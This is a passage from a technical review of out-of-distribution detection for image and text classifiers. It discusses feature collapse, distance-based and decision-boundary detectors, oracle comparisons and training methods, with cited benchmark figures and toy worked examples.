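Collapse can also be partial. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) studies OOD images that get a high score for one known class. Its theoretical model assumes that such an image shares local details with that class but not its overall structure. The image's scores for the other classes then follow a different pattern from those of real members of the class. For example, a dog image that scores high for "cat" may still have different scores for "horse" and "truck" than a real cat image would.

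Distance in feature space may not separate new inputs from familiar ones, even when the features contain the evidence needed to do so. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this on text and scanned documents. When all memos were removed from a document classifier's training data, nearest-neighbour distance distinguished them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 92.4%. When the new class was posts about Mac hardware in a collection of online discussions, every detector built using only ID data scored between 51% and 60%. A linear classifier trained with the correct ID and OOD labels reached 88.2%, using measurements of how the same network responds when parts of it are switched off. The network therefore responded differently to the new posts, but the detectors could not identify which differences mattered from ID data alone.

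*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) argues that if only a few directions in feature space carry the evidence that an object is unfamiliar, a distance that adds up all directions dilutes it. The paper recommends reading features before the layers that serve only the known classes, because later layers need not preserve what sets an unknown object apart. However, adding earlier layers to box monitors on CIFAR-100 made near-OOD detection worse.

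### Familiar objects far from the training features

If the cat-and-truck network kept all three numbers, the dog would be 0.6 units from the reference cat, and the detector could flag it. But the cat photographed at night would be 0.7 units away, so the detector would rank it as more unfamiliar than the dog. Keeping more information protects against feature collapse, but it also lets harmless changes add to the distance.

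Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) found in *ImageNet-OOD* that detectors react more strongly to a change in appearance than to a new class. Li and colleagues add that designers try to make classifiers ignore such changes. Convolutional layers respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears, and training on altered copies of images teaches the network to ignore the alterations. Detecting a change of camera or lighting therefore depends on the network responding to changes it was designed to ignore.

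In his doctoral thesis, *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2022), Kamil Szyc found that pictures that look alike to a person sometimes had distant features, and that pictures from different classes sometimes had close ones. He concludes that the usual division into near-OOD and far-OOD images is inaccurate because it follows human judgement of similarity, while the detector uses the network's features.

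The distances also depend on which network computes them. Szyc found that a slightly different state of the model can drastically change how well a detector works, and advises caution with published results. A later paper by Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, reports unstable results across three variations of the same two network designs. Some detectors are more stable than others. In the OpenOOD comparison on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour results varied far less between training runs than Mahalanobis results. These results are averages over several OOD collections, which can hide larger swings on a single one. Szyc found the density-based Local Outlier Factor the most stable on large images and many classes.

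A designer who retrains or updates the classifier should rebuild the reference set and repeat the OOD tests, because the old detection rates were measured in the previous version's feature space.

### Far images that the classifier gets right

An image can be far from the references and still get the right label. Suppose a new camera pushes 100 images past the alarm threshold, and the classifier labels 92 of them correctly. Rejecting all 100 would prevent 8 errors but discard 92 correct labels. An image can also be close to the references and get the wrong label. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the dogs lay among the cats, but every label the network could give them was wrong.

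Bonnasse-Gahot found that feature distance carries some information about errors. But in Gogulapati's tests, softmax confidence, which the classifier already computes, detected errors better than feature distance did.

*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes that a detector should accept an image if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, whatever the image's source. Under this definition, 92 of the 100 alarms about the new camera are false. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* likewise argues against treating these detectors mainly as a way to spot new classes. Under the 2023 definition, however, the correct verdict depends on the classifier, so a test set needs new labels for each new version.

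### Attraction towards a known class

If familiar images belong near a known class, a detector might improve by moving each new feature vector towards the closest class before scoring it. This should raise the familiarity scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. Wang and Xiao (2026) tested the idea in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* with a simulated physical system. Stored training features act as potential wells on a sphere, and a new feature vector starts at rest and rolls towards them. The detector records the highest affinity to any class along the path and treats higher values as more familiar.

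This affinity can only rise or stay the same, but AUROC depends on the order of ID and OOD images. Suppose an ID image starts at 0.60 and an OOD image at 0.55. If the motion raises them to 0.65 and 0.70, both look more familiar and their order is now wrong. Wang and Xiao show that, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{after}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{before}}=P(\text{corrected})-P(\text{spoiled}),$$

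where a corrected pair goes from the wrong order to the right one and a spoiled pair does the reverse. If the motion corrects 4% of pairs and spoils 6%, AUROC falls by two percentage points.

They chose the rule and the number of steps on ImageNet, where AUROC rose from 71.8% to 72.9% on held-out validation images. With the same settings, AUROC fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Spoiled pairs outnumbered corrected ones in all nine runs. None of the 20,205 paths they checked ended up favouring a different class, so class switching can't explain the loss.

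A very small movement can change the order only of pairs whose scores were already almost equal. In a separate experiment with small pushes away from the class centre, Wang and Xiao looked at the 5% of pairs with the closest scores. In 14 of 15 runs, the average relative change among these pairs had the same sign as the change in AUROC. The average over all pairs had the opposite sign to the change in AUROC on all three datasets to which they transferred the settings.

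The study examines moving features, so it does not directly test ordinary distance scores. But it weakens the intuition behind them, because OOD images can be drawn to a known class as strongly as images that belong to it.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause that no better distance can remove. A feature-based detector asks whether an image's features are far from those seen in training. The designer wants to know whether the image comes from a different source. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on the ratio

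$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})},$$

and ID images provide no information about the numerator.

In an example with a single feature, ID values are normally distributed around 0 and OOD values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Distance from the ID centre gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Using the value itself as the score gives 92.1%, because it takes into account which side of the ID centre OOD values lie on. If OOD values were centred on −2 instead, distance would still give 85.5% but the value itself would give 7.9%, so choosing the better score requires knowing in advance which side they will be on.

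To measure the problem on real features, Li and colleagues fitted an "oracle" to each of four networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested on new images from the same two sources. They treat its errors as irreducible, meaning that no detector using those features could do better, although strictly this holds only for linear detectors.

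Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular OOD collection raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But on one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. The designer can't know which directions to keep without the OOD images.

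#### The best reply

The oracle has already seen the kind of OOD image in the test, an advantage that no deployed detector will have. Lee and Kang (2026) measured the size of this advantage in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They do not discuss the critique, but their results bear directly on it. They fitted linear classifiers to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 designs, and tested each classifier in two ways. They compared the classifiers with VarRatio, a score that needs no OOD images.

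| AUROC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, familiar OOD source | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Linear classifier, new OOD source | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| VarRatio | 89.1% | 80.8% |

On ImageNet, VarRatio trails the oracle, a linear classifier, by almost ten points when the test uses the same source the oracle was trained on. When the test uses a source the oracle was not trained on, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points, and on CIFAR-100 VarRatio is ahead by 6. The oracle mostly learns to recognise one dataset. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network changed each of the oracle's four results by less than half a point, so the restriction to linear rules matters little here.

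VarRatio divides the squared distance to the nearest class mean by the variance of the squared distances to all class means, and takes the logarithm. An image with squared distances of 2, 10 and 12 to three class means scores −2.2. One with squared distances of 6, 8 and 10 scores 0.8, because it is not especially close to any class. Lee and Kang found that such scores transfer well because they do not depend on which class is closest. Two OOD collections may lie near different classes and still get similar scores, if their positions relative to those classes are the same.

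Li and colleagues are right that distance measures something different from what the designer wants to know. But much of the shortfall they measure arises because no detector can know in advance what inputs will arrive. This does not account for feature collapse, since even the oracle fails when dogs and cats have the same features.

### Features from large pretrained models

A network trained to distinguish thousands of kinds of object has to keep far more detail than one trained to separate cats from trucks. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, report a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 85.0% for a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet and 91.8% for a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, both tested on the same four OOD collections. The two networks differ in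 design as well as training, so pretraining may account for only part of the gain.

Increasing model size alone does not eliminate the overlap between ID and OOD images in feature space. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, up to the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images. The error that the oracle could not remove shrank very slowly with scale and was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2. The best of six ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found a similar overlap in CLIP, the network that matches images with text. ID images usually fit the name of some known class better than OOD images do, but OOD images that resemble a known class can fit its name just as well.

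A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at OOD detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared many ways of training a network and found that average OOD detection performance rose with accuracy at first, then fell as accuracy increased further. Each detector's performance depended heavily on how its method interacted with the way the network was trained.

These tests may also overstate how well pretrained models detect unfamiliar objects, because the pretraining data probably included pictures of the "unknown" classes. Good results on fur seals and spiders don't show how well the features would work for an object that no model was trained on.

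### Training that keeps features apart

One way to prevent collapse is to require that different images have different features. A two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, constraint demands that for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;d_F(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2))\;\le\;K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d_I$ is the distance between the images and $d_F$ the distance between their features. The lower limit rules out collapse. With $K_L=0.5$, the dog in the toy example must be at least 0.3 units from the reference cat. But the cat at night must then be at least 0.35 units away. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance between images is hard to choose. Pixel distance is a poor candidate because brightness dominates it.

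*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) enforces the constraint with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. This approach worked nearly ideally on a toy dataset. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduce collapse and can improve detection on simple tasks, but do not significantly improve it on more complex ones. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

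Supervised contrastive training has produced larger gains, although it does not constrain unknown images. In Liu and Qin's tests on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 33.7% to 12.2%, while classification accuracy stayed almost the same.

Related methods train the features around several learned centres, or prototypes, for each class. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined one that gives each CIFAR-100 class six prototypes. They found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes in almost the same place, including prototypes for leopards and tigers. If training can leave two known classes overlapping, it offers little assurance that an animal the network has never seen will lie far from the known classes. Their own method sets the number of prototypes for each class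 by how varied its images are.

Training on OOD images mainly helps a network detect similar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unknown" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers. Detection improved on most collections of new classes, but accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

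### Distance to the decision boundary

A detector can also measure how far a feature vector is from the point where the classifier would change its answer. Liu and Qin found that ID images tend to lie farther from these boundaries than OOD images. For an image with feature vector $z$ and predicted class $p$, the estimated distance to the region of another class $c$ is

$$D_c(z)=\frac{|(w_p-w_c)\cdot z+b_p-b_c|}{\lVert w_p-w_c\rVert},$$

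where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the output layer. The method averages this over all the other classes and divides by the distance from $z$ to the mean of the training features. A low result sets off the alarm. With two classes, weights of (3, 0) and (0, 4), and no constants, the vector (4, 1) is (12 − 4)/5 = 1.6 units from the boundary. If the training mean is (1, 1), which is 3 units away, the result is 0.53.

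The method stores only the mean of the reference images. On CIFAR-10 it added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds of classification, while the nearest-neighbour detector took 1.95 milliseconds in total. The table gives average FPR95 over four OOD collections.

| ID images | Training | Nearest neighbour | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 33.7% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 12.2% | 11.9% |
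| ImageNet | Ordinary | 54.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 38.5% | 37.8% |

Boundary distance has a slightly better average in every row, but changing the training made a far larger difference than changing the score. On Textures with the ordinary ImageNet network, however, nearest-neighbour distance did much better, missing only 11.8% of OOD images while boundary distance missed 37.5%.

Boundary distance also fails under feature collapse, because it is measured in the same features. If the cat-and-truck network's decision boundary is at a fur value of 0.5, the dog and the reference cat are both 0.4 units from it.

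In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) replace Liu and Qin's formula with a search. For each of the other classes, they look for a nearby feature vector that the network would assign to that class, then average the distances to these vectors. On CIFAR-100, their better version reached an AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 82.9% for nearest-neighbour distance and 82.0% for Liu and Qin's formula. On CIFAR-10, their best FPR95 was 25.8%, slightly worse than the 24.1% and 23.8% of the two older methods.

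Stoica and colleagues attribute their gains to a more precise distance, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since Liu and Qin found their own formula accurate to within 1.5%. The search relies on nearest neighbours, so the result probably also reflects how far the image is from actual examples of the other classes. The OOD images in the CIFAR-100 test were house numbers, textures and scenes, so the 97.1% does not measure how well the method would handle an unfamiliar animal or vehicle.
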